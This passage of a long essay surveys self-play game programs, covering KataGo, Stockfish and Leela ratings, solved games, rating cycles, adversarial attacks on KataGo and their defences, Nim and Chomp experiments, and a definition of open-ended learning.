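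Neumann and Gros suggest that this forgetting happens because opening positions have to be relearned as a program improves. The usual result from an opening changes, while the result of a nearly finished game hardly does. A large network may keep predicting thousands of endings correctly but fail to relearn the opening. This remains a hypothesis, and leaving late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem. The same failure may not occur in chess and Go, where the range of positions doesn't narrow in the same way, since a Go board is usually full at the end and checkmate can come with many pieces left. Oware still shows that the training procedure can cause a plateau, or even a decline, before the network or the game reaches its limit.

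### The same strength for a fiftieth of the compute

Better methods can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given strength. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program developed by David Wu at the trading firm Jane Street. Like AlphaZero, it learns only by self-play. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, had trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. KataGo surpassed ELF's final network after 19 days on at most 28 processors of the same type. It used 1.4 processor-years of compute, compared with about 74 for ELF. This roughly fiftyfold reduction is equivalent to between five and six doublings of compute.

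One of Wu's changes addresses a conflict between training the policy and training the value. Each game gives the value only one result to learn from, so value training benefits from many quick games. Policy training needs long searches, because a short search seldom departs far from the network's first guess. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a much shorter one on the rest, and trains only on positions where it ran the full search. For most of the run, the limit was 1,000 simulations for a full search and 200 for a short one.

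KataGo also gives each move it tries a minimum number of simulations. Without this minimum, a search like AlphaZero's may drop a good but unusual move after one low evaluation, even with the noise AlphaZero adds. Most of the moves tried this way turn out to be bad, so KataGo then removes the forced simulations from the training target to keep the network from learning to expect bad moves.

KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board, in addition to who will win. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not. Wu found that these extra targets still helped when the networks had reached about professional strength. He also added layers that summarise the whole board, since a distant group of stones can affect the best local move.

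The network grew during the run from 6 blocks of layers to 10, 15 and finally 20, the same size as ELF's. This agrees with Neumann and Gros's later finding in smaller games that small networks made the best use of limited compute, while larger ones became worth using as training went on.

Some of Wu's improvements would work in other games, but predicting ownership depends on the rules of Go, and he also gave the network some inputs designed for Go. He concludes that such inputs are still useful, even though AlphaZero succeeded without them. The general methods may also save different amounts of compute in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between chess and Go.

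### KataGo's public run

KataGo's training continued long after it overtook ELF. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its latest networks at that time had taken more than 15,000 processor-days to train, compared with 513 when it passed ELF. This is about 29 times as much compute, or nearly five doublings. Since November 2020, volunteers have generated the training games on their own computers.

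The KataGo project has repeatedly found stronger networks by changing their design. According to its training site, the project began using a 60-block network for self-play in January 2022. A year later, a new 18-block design was about as strong and ran faster. In April 2024, KataGo listed an 18-block network as its strongest, and the following month it introduced a 28-block version that beat the 18-block series in early tests with equal thinking time. In March 2026, an outside contributor released another strong 28-block network, trained mostly on the project's existing games but with a different method of adjusting the parameters. By July 2026, the top-rated network was a wide 40-block one provided by the same contributor and the company ZhiziGo.

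These changes are further evidence that one network can stop improving before the method reaches its limit. They do not show that self-play alone produced all the later progress, because people redesigned the networks and the training, and the newest network also used games from outside the project.

The ratings on KataGo's graph may be slightly inflated, according to the project's site, because the networks play only each other. The rating games also favour large, slow networks because each network gets the same number of simulations, not the same time. The project estimates that doubling a network's speed is worth 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network that rates 200 points higher but takes twice as long per position may be no stronger on the same hardware.

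The KataGo project gives random play a rating of zero, and one early 40-block network was rated about 13,227. Nobody can measure such a large gap directly, so the rating comes from adding up many small differences. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector, explains that a lead of 1,150 points means that a network beats others three to one, which beat others three to one, and so on for six steps. It doesn't mean that the first network would beat the last 750 to one.

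lightvector also gives a rule of thumb that agrees with the small-game experiments: across many games, Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of learning, the size of the network or the search time per move. On that rule, the number of new games matters less than how they compare with those already played. The run's total rose from 59.7 million training games in April 2024 to 95.3 million in July 2026, which is only about two thirds of a doubling. Larger networks use more computation per game, so total compute rose faster than the count of games. At the average pace of those two years, about 300,000 games a week, the project would need another six years to double its total. At the 133,000 games that volunteers added in one week of July 2026, it would need almost fourteen.

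## How close the programs are to perfect play

KataGo's networks were still getting stronger in July 2026, but no program can keep improving forever against a perfect opponent. If a game is a draw with perfect play, the best anyone can score against such an opponent is half a point per game. Researchers know how to play only a few games perfectly. In chess and Go, they can only estimate how far the programs are from perfect play, and ratings are a poor measure of that distance. In chess, for example, the ratings of the best engines bunch together even while the engines improve.

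### Solved games

In checkers, or English draughts, programs have reached perfect play. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates human-level play to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. The date is approximate, since Chinook never beat Tinsley. Progress towards perfect play continued for another 13 years, until a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

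Schaeffer's team worked backwards from finished games to find the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. It then searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached those positions. To show that one side can avoid losing, the team needed only one good move for that side in each position, though it had to consider every reply by the opponent. It could therefore skip most of the positions possible in checkers.

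Mathematicians call a game "weakly solved" when they have a proof of this kind. The proof gives each side a way to avoid losing from the starting position, but it doesn't give the result of positions that this way of playing never reaches. It also doesn't show how to beat weaker players, because it doesn't distinguish between moves that keep the draw, even if one of them sets a trap that most people would fall into.

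Perfect play doesn't correspond to any one Elo rating. Suppose two checkers programs never make a losing move, but against the same club player, one wins 5 games in 100 and draws the rest, while the other wins 90 and draws 10. Their ratings would be nearly 500 points apart by the Elo formula, though a perfect opponent could beat neither. AI Impacts points out that programs could still get better at beating imperfect opponents after 2007.

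In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a computer proof that Othello is also a draw on its standard 8×8 board. In Go, Erik van der Werf and colleagues solved the 5×5 board in 2002 and found that the first player can take the whole board. Nobody has solved chess or full-size Go, which is played on 361 points instead of 25.

### Stockfish after AlphaZero

For chess, the best evidence comes from the later history of Stockfish. AlphaZero's learning curve had flattened by the time it beat the 2016 version, and it was unclear whether there was much left to learn about chess. By January 2020, Stockfish's developers rated version 11, which still judged positions with a formula written by people, as 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. AlphaZero had led that earlier version by only 50 to 100 points. AlphaZero never played version 11, and rating gaps depend on the conditions,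 but AlphaZero had probably levelled off some way short of perfect play.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", which programmers had first used in shogi. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, which describe where the pieces stand, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This saves a lot of time because Stockfish evaluates so many positions. In a test reported in *Useful data*, switching off the shortcut reduced the engine's speed by 46 per cent and lowered its rating by about 68 Elo points.

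Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network added 93 points over 60,000 games with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. It added 89 points in games with twice as much time and eight processor threads. The network kept improving, and in August 2023 the developers deleted the old formula. By then the formula was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish wiki, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

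The first networks learned from millions of positions that Stockfish itself had evaluated with a moderately deep search. For version 14, in July 2021, Stockfish's developers mixed billions of such positions with billions that Leela had evaluated. Leela's share of the data then grew. The developers trained the networks for Stockfish 18 on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network.

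Stockfish therefore now gets much of its ability to evaluate positions indirectly from Leela's self-play, while people still write and tune its search. Each release combines changes to the evaluation and the search, so the published gains don't show how much came from Leela's data and don't cleanly compare human engineering with self-play.

### Ten years of ratings

Computer Chess Index, an unofficial rating list, covers every Stockfish release since 2016, all tested on the same type of processor from a standard set of eight-move openings. The table gives its ratings at three time limits, each with a small increment per move. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

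| Version | Released | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 2 min 24 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |
| Gain from 8 to 18 | | 521 | 348 | 356 |

Stockfish gained about 50 per cent more in the fastest games than in the slower ones. Progress has slowed at every time limit. Between versions 8 and 16, the engine gained 72 rating points a year in the fastest games and 47 in the slowest. Between versions 16 and 18, it gained about 15 a year in the fastest and 17 in the slowest. Small differences on the rating list mean little, since a new version sometimes scores slightly below the one before.

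The developers' own figures show no such slowdown in recent releases. The developers claim gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17 over 16, up to 46 for 18 over 17, and up to 44 for 19 over 18, where "up to" means the best result among their tests. They put version 17.1, released between 17 and 18, up to 20 points above 17, so the gains for 17.1 and 18 overlap.

Longer-established lists agree with the slower columns of the table. CEGT (2024) provisionally rated version 17 only 5 points above version 16, after 1,800 games with five minutes per side plus three seconds per move. CCRL, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, found no difference over almost the same period. It rated both version 17 and a development version from June 2023 at 3642, with margins of error of 13 and 11 points, and ran both on four processors. A contributor quotes these figures in *ShahChess no. 1 on CCRL?*, a thread started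 by chesskobra.

*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the time limit on that CCRL list as 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move, which the testers adjust to the speed of an older Intel processor. CCRL was only starting to test Stockfish 19 that week. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, by the independent tester Schröder, still shows clear progress in fast games. Version 18 won 916 of 3,000 games against version 15 and lost 142, a lead of about 92 points. Computer Chess Index finds the same gap in its fastest games, and 29 points of it lie between versions 17.1 and 18.

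### Why draws compress the ratings

These results could mean that Stockfish has almost nothing left to learn about slow chess. But version 17 drew 84 per cent of its games on the slower CCRL list, and the Elo formula turns even a clear advantage into a small number when most games are drawn. Suppose one engine wins 8 per cent of its games against another, loses 2 per cent and draws 90 per cent. Its score is 0.08 + 0.45 = 0.53, so its lead is

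400 · log₁₀(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 21 points

The engine wins four times as often as it loses. With the same ratio and no draws, its lead would be 241 Elo points.

This also limits how far ahead a perfect player could be. An engine that drew 90 per cent of its games against perfect play and lost the rest would score 0.45 per game, putting it only 35 rating points behind. With 98 per cent draws, it would be 7 points behind. Ratings can therefore level off while the engines still make mistakes, because a player starting from an ordinary opening position can make a mistake or two without losing.

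Draws have become more common as engines have improved. Stockfish 6 drew 57 per cent of its games against unspecified opponents in 2015, according to figures a contributor posted in *CCRL draw percentage?*. On the blitz list of CCRL (2026), where each side has two minutes plus one second per move, the ten highest-rated engines drew between 75 and 90 per cent of their games. In Barua's (2024) thread, *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, Graham Banks, who tests engines for CCRL, explains that the top engines look too far ahead to outplay each other easily. Stockfish's developers say that engines of similar strength now draw almost every game from a balanced opening when they have plenty of time and fast hardware.

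An experiment on the Stockfish wiki separates the effect of draws from real progress. The developers played version 17 against version 14 from balanced openings, using each opening twice so that each engine had White once. They counted the pairs of games in which each engine scored more, counting 2–0 wins double and ignoring ties. Each row of the table covers 35,840 pairs.

| Time per side | Elo lead of version 17 | Pairs won for each pair lost | Extra time version 14 needed to catch up |
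|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 108 | 36 | about 6 times |
| 1 minute | 72 | 112 | about 16 times |

With more time, version 17's Elo lead shrank by a third, but its ratio of pairs won to pairs lost tripled. Catching up by thinking longer also became harder for version 14. The last figure in the table is an extrapolation, because the longest test gave version 14 only eight times as much time, and it still lost. Even so, by both measures the improvement between these versions mattered more in slower games, although the Elo ratings suggest that it mattered less. The smaller gains at long time limits since 2016 are therefore weak evidence that Stockfish is near perfect play.

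Some programmers leave draws out when they calculate ratings. A contributor to *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* calls these ratings "WILO", for wins and losses, and writes that they don't shrink as thinking time increases. A drawback is that an engine that wins eight games and loses two gets the same lead whether the match had ten games or a thousand.

### Why contests start from unbalanced openings

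Organisers also reduce draws by choosing the openings. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a panel picks starting positions in which one side already has a clear advantage, roughly on the border between a win and a draw. The engines play each position twice, swapping colours. An engine that plays the position slightly better may win with the advantage and draw without it, scoring 1½ points out of 2.

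Stefan Pohl, who publishes sets of unbalanced openings, took the first moves of games between strong human players and had an engine evaluate the resulting positions. *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* compares the sets using matches between Stockfish 16 and Torch, another strong engine, with three minutes per side plus one second per move. In 1,000 games from ordinary openings, Stockfish won 64, lost 20 and drew 916, a lead of 15 Elo points. In 1,000 games from a large unbalanced set that the Stockfish project also uses for its tests, it won 375, lost 155 and drew 470, a lead of 78 Elo points.

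The engines hadn't changed, so the extra 63 points came from the choice of openings. This probably explains part of why developers claim larger gains for new versions than the small ones on CEGT and CCRL, which use balanced openings. The openings can also be too unbalanced. If White nearly always wins, each engine wins its game as White and most pairs are tied. Pohl recommends a set that produces draws in 45 to 60 per cent of games. With the most unbalanced sets he tried in detail, about a third of the games were drawn, and Stockfish's lead in the 1,000-game matches fell to around 70 points.

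A contributor to *The trouble with UHO* objects that unbalanced openings greatly exaggerate the difference between engines. A network may also be better at positions that arise naturally than at ones neither side would choose. The contributor concedes that with top engines, many processors and long games, normal openings would show a difference of roughly zero. The two kinds of test measure different things, so neither gives the one true gap in strength. Balanced openings measure how often the better engine gets a better result in ordinary chess, which now rarely happens, while unbalanced ones measure skill in positions where a small error is enough to change the result.

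Under TCEC conditions, Stockfish is clearly ahead of Leela but doesn't win every game. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Stockfish won 36 games of the final, lost 21 and drew 43. Leela scored between 41½ and 48 points out of 100 in each of the six finals from season 23 to season 28, according to figures in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). In 2026 Leela did not reach the final, and Stockfish beat another engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that this was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row.

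### Mistakes that Stockfish still makes

Pairs of games also allow a stricter test than any rating. If the opening is a win for one side, a perfect player wins with that side and at worst loses with the other. If the opening is a draw, a perfect player at worst draws both games. Either way it scores at least one point out of two, so it never loses a pair, whoever the opponent is. An engine that loses a pair must have made at least one move that worsened its result, unless it ran out of time or crashed.

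By this test, Stockfish is not perfect. On the wiki, version 17 lost 131 pairs to version 14 from balanced openings with a minute per side, and 195 from unbalanced ones, out of 35,840 each time. Version 19 still loses some pairs to version 18, though it wins more than three times as many. Even with longer thinking time on powerful hardware, Stockfish lost at least three of its 50 pairs against Leela in the 2025 TCEC final.

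The number of lost pairs is only a minimum for the number of mistakes Stockfish makes, because an opponent may fail to punish a mistake or may make one of its own in the same pair. A perfect opponent would punish every mistake, and nobody knows how many more pairs Stockfish would lose to one. Long runs of draws between top engines don't show how close they are to perfect play either. Two engines can agree that a position is equal when it is lost, and if neither finds the winning plan, the game ends in a draw. Now that Stockfish learns from Leela's evaluations, the two engines are more likely to share such errors.

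Researchers can compare Stockfish with perfect play directly in endgames with six pieces or fewer. Its developers tested how much stronger each version became when it could look up the answers in endgame tables. The tables added 14 to 17 points to versions 6 to 11, 7 points to version 12, the first with a neural network, and less than 3 points to version 15, with a margin of error of 1.4. The test used fast games from unbalanced openings, which makes small differences easier to see. Even without the tables, version 15 seldom made a mistake that changed the result of such an endgame. But these endgames are the simplest positions in chess, and they come after most of the decisions in a game.

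The middle of the game is harder to assess. Stockfish misevaluated the fortress in its game against Leela despite a very long search. Its developers say Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses much better than earlier versions, so the program was still improving in 2026 in positions where more search had not helped. It is not known how often such positions decide a game between top engines.

### Go without a reference point

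In Go, researchers have even less to measure against. The usual rules give White a fixed number of points for moving second, including a half point that makes draws impossible, so draws don't compress Go ratings as they do chess ratings. Near perfect play, however, the same colour would win almost every game. Two players who alternated colours would each win about half, so Go ratings would bunch together too.

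KataGo's public run doesn't suggest that Go programs have reached this stage. Newer networks kept beating older ones, and a perfect player who takes each colour equally often can't lose more than half of its games, so the older networks were making mistakes that changed the result. The run can't show how many mistakes the newest networks make, because only a stronger player could reveal them.

The number of extra stones in a handicap game measures a gap in skill without using Elo. Before AlphaGo, professionals often guessed, with only their feel for the game as evidence, that the best of them would need three or four stones against a perfect player. In December 2019 Lee Sedol played the Korean program HanDol twice with a two-stone handicap, winning one game and losing the other. Two games are far too few for an estimate, and they compare a program with a person. At most they give a rough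 idea of how far people are from perfect play, since a perfect player would be at least as strong as HanDol.

The two units also give different estimates. At Christiano's rate of about 230 Elo points per stone, AlphaGo Zero's lead of roughly 1,700 points over Lee Sedol would be worth seven stones. HanDol was a different program, and AlphaGo Zero never played Lee Sedol, but even without those differences the conversion is doubtful at this level. An Elo gap depends on how often a player wins, while a handicap depends on how many points the player wins by. As players get better and more consistent, a lead of a few points wins a larger share of games, so each stone is worth more Elo.

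Near perfect play, the difference between measuring a gap in Elo and measuring it in handicap stones becomes extreme. If a Go program lost every even game against a perfect player by two or three points, the Elo gap between them would be infinite. Yet the program would be less than one stone weaker, because the smallest traditional handicap, moving first without giving White any compensation, is worth about seven points and would be more than enough to let it win.

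## Whether a higher rating means sounder play

A program can gain rating by eliminating mistakes that its opponents exploit. In self-play, a program loses no games to a mistake that its copies share, so the mistake can remain after a lot of training even as the rating rises.

### Cycles that a rating cannot show

Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, so if A is rated above B and B above C, the formula predicts that A will usually beat C. Rock-paper-scissors does not fit this pattern, because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, their best-fitting Elo ratings are equal, so the formula predicts an even score in every match, even though one player wins every game of each match.

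Cycles can also cause the self-play bias that DeepMind guarded against when it rated AlphaGo Zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new version of a program scores 76 per cent against the version before it, a lead of 200 rating points. Adding up the leads puts the fourth version 600 points above the first, with an expected score of 97 per cent against it. But if each version wins only by countering the previous version's particular way of playing, the fourth may play exactly like the first and score 50 per cent against it. Matches between all the versions would reveal this cycle, but not a weakness that none of them exploits.

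Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles matter less as players improve. The height of their spinning top represents strength, and its width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. There are few ways to lose to everybody, many middling styles with their own strengths and weaknesses, and few ways to play really well. A learner would therefore meet most of the cycles while improving and few at the highest levels of play.

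They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each player can use its early moves to signal an identity number, by placing stones on its own half of the board in a particular order. The players then look up the two numbers in a table fixed in advance, and the one the table marks as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of that size. These strategies are absurd and weak, however, so the proof doesn't show how large the cycles are among strong players.

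The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players for each of several board games by varying the settings of search programs, and some of these players tried to lose. They found the spinning-top shape in every game, and in data from a StarCraft program. But they tested Go only on boards of 3×3 and 4×4 points, and they didn't train any of the board-game players to exploit a particular opponent. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the strongest cycles at middling ratings.

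Cycles must disappear at perfect play, where nobody loses a pair of games. It is harder to tell whether they have already become unimportant among today's programs.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested this on the full-size Go board by training a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. The adversary started from random play and trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. To predict KataGo's replies, its search used KataGo's policy network, which the researchers could run on any position without seeing its weights. The untrained adversary would have lost every game to the latest KataGo, so the researchers started with earlier versions and later increased KataGo's search.

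The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's compute. It exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute.

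The second adversary exploits a real misjudgement by KataGo. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo fails to detect that such a cyclic group is in danger. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

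The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it runs 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search reduces the weakness but is not a practical way to eliminate it.

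Yet amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No set of ratings can fit this cycle, because a score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 Elo points above it, and the amateurs higher still.

People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the server KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other strong Go programs in the same way.

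These results show that a program can be far stronger than any person in ordinary play and still lose to a weak player with the right strategy. More self-play raised KataGo's rating without removing the flaw. In tests without search, the attack also worked against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. This doesn't disprove the spinning-top picture, which allows for wide cycles below the top.

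### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of the self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used just 32 simulations per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, using a variation of the same attack.

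*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined this defence and two others. The researchers first tested later KataGo networks, which the developer had trained with more cyclic positions. They then ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge a group's safety locally, and that this might fail on large rings.

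| Defence | KataGo's or the new program's simulations | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use cyclic groups, but another adversary used a different method to win 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, before the May network in the table, the developer added examples of this attack and more cyclic positions to KataGo's training.

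The defences did help. The separate adversary's win rate against the program trained for nine rounds fell from 81 per cent at 512 simulations to 4 per cent at 4,096. The defended programs also resisted the attacks they had trained against. Yet Tseng and colleagues could usually find a new variation of the attack with a fraction of the compute used for the defence. People see little difference between these variations, and even novices can learn to defend against them.

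The transformer result makes convolution unlikely to be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. An opponent with the same misjudgement has no reason to build a ring around its own stones or to attack one, so few training games would correct the error. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. This agrees with an experiment by Czarnecki and colleagues, in which a simple learning procedure kept cycling among strategies with a small population but usually reached the best ones with a large enough population.

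Training against a broader range of opponents takes more compute, though. In the nine rounds of training, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them. These tests cover KataGo only up to May 2024, so they don't show how well its 2026 networks would resist such attacks.

### Nim, where a simple rule gives the right move

In Go, researchers find a program's mistakes only when an opponent exploits them, but in Nim they can check every move directly. Nim players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

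The correct strategy in Nim depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. A player can find it by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If any count is odd, the player to move can win by making them all even. Otherwise, that player will lose against correct play. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary, so the columns contain 1, 2, 2 and 5 ones from left to right. Removing the heap of nine leaves 0, 2, 2 and 4, so this move wins.

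In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-type program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any position, unlike chess, where each player has their own pieces. The table shows how often the value network correctly identified which player was winning.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy |
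|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

The program's rating against its earlier versions rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it was nearly flat after about 420 rounds of training. By then the program had gained some rating, even though its value network was no better than a coin toss at telling won positions from lost ones and its policy was hardly better than random choice.

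Parity is hard for a neural network to learn because a partly correct rule is of little use. In chess, a network that has learned only to count pieces already predicts many results. In Nim, changing one binary digit changes whether a column is odd or even, so the winner can change while most of the position looks the same. Self-play makes this harder because the program's mistakes decide many early games, so the network learns from wrong results.

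Poor guidance from the network can also make the search fail. From the starting position with seven heaps, the program did not find any of the three winning moves after more than four million simulations, over six times the number of positions in the whole game. A simple program could work out the result of every position exactly. In a position with five heaps, the policy network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4 per cent, and the search tried the only winning move about nine times in four million simulations.

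To test whether the network or the training method was to blame, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network, which suggests that the network was the problem. But the value table was no more accurate than the value network, and they did not run this test with seven heaps. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which does not require calculating parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds.

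These experiments show that the method can fail on a simple game, but they don't show that it has to. The program used a network that processes the heaps in order, although their order doesn't matter in Nim. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that a more suitable design or other versions of AlphaZero's search might do better.

### What exact answers add in Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used Connect Four and Chomp, two other games in which a computer can check the moves exactly. In Chomp, players take turns biting off the corner of a chocolate bar, and whoever eats the last, poisoned square loses. Chomp is impartial, like Nim, and a winning player must always leave the opponent in one of a particular set of lost positions.

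AlphaZero's method produced strong but imperfect play in Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, the program strayed from the best line of play. In Chomp, it didn't always leave the opponent in a lost position, even when the network received several recent positions at once.

Kong and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for matching the known best moves. On a 10×11 Chomp board, the program made no mistakes in the full games they tested, and on a 9×10 board it made few. In Connect Four, it matched the best moves more often and made its first mistake later, but it didn't play perfectly.

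The Chomp result suggests that the network could learn much better play than self-play had taught it. In Connect Four, exact answers were not enough, although Neumann and Gros's best networks had come within about ten Elo points of a perfect player through self-play alone. The remaining errors there may therefore depend on the network and the amount of training. Developers can train on exact answers only where they already know them, which rules out most of chess and Go.

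### How many such errors matter in chess

Nim and Chomp are unusual because one small change to a position can reverse the result. In chess and Go, a position that looks good usually is good, and when it isn't, search often corrects the network's mistake. Zhou and Riis found examples of both when they tested Leela on chess positions.

In one position with a forced checkmate in two moves, Leela's policy network gave the wrong first move a probability of about 61 per cent, but the search found the mate after examining 15 positions. In a chess endgame constructed to work like a small game of Nim, the policy network preferred a losing pawn move, and the search corrected it almost at once. In a position from a real game against Stockfish, however, Leela missed a forced mate in five even after searching more than a million positions. An alpha-beta search would normally find it almost immediately.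 Because these examples were selected, they show that search can hide the policy network's errors and sometimes fails to, but not how often either happens.

KataGo's adversary is also an unusual opponent. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness before them. They also accept that Go programs may be more vulnerable than programs for other games. An error that never comes up in normal play matters little to someone who uses KataGo to study Go, but it becomes serious once an opponent knows about it and can steer the game towards it.

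### What "superhuman" means

KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it beats the best people when both sides play normally. A stricter definition would require that no person can beat the program reliably, and the version of KataGo that Pelrine played did not meet it.

Zhou and Riis similarly distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can avoid positions it would play badly, much as the proof for checkers covers only the positions needed to secure a draw. KataGo was not a champion in this sense either, because it lost games that began from an empty board.

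Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by a player's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible counter-strategy does against that player than against a perfect one. Nobody can calculate this for a full-size Go program, but a successful adversary gives a minimum. No opponent can average more than 50 per cent against a perfect player over both colours, so if an adversary wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

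A high rating does not limit how often a program can lose to an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. KataGo is rated thousands of points above its early networks, which is evidence of progress against other KataGo networks, and its results against people show that much of this progress carries over to normal opponents. To learn how it would do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses, researchers have to train one and report how much compute that opponent needed and how much search KataGo was allowed.

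## What open-ended learning requires and whether a board game supplies it

A program can play very well without its learning being open-ended. Researchers long used the term "open-ended" loosely. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a definition precise enough to apply to AlphaZero.

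### A definition that depends on the observer

In the definition, a system produces a sequence of "artifacts" and an observer tries to predict them. For AlphaZero, the artifacts are the successive versions of the program during training. The observer studies the artifacts up to time t, then predicts the one at a later time T. The expected error is E[ℓ(t, T)], where ℓ is an error measure the observer chooses in advance.

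The system is novel if something harder to predict always lies ahead, however much the observer has already seen:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always makes later artifacts easier to predict:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer. The table illustrates the two conditions with made-up error values. The system is novel if the errors increase along each row, and learnable if they decrease down each column.

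| Versions the observer has studied | Error on version 301 | Error on version 401 | Error on version 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| First 200 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| First 300 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

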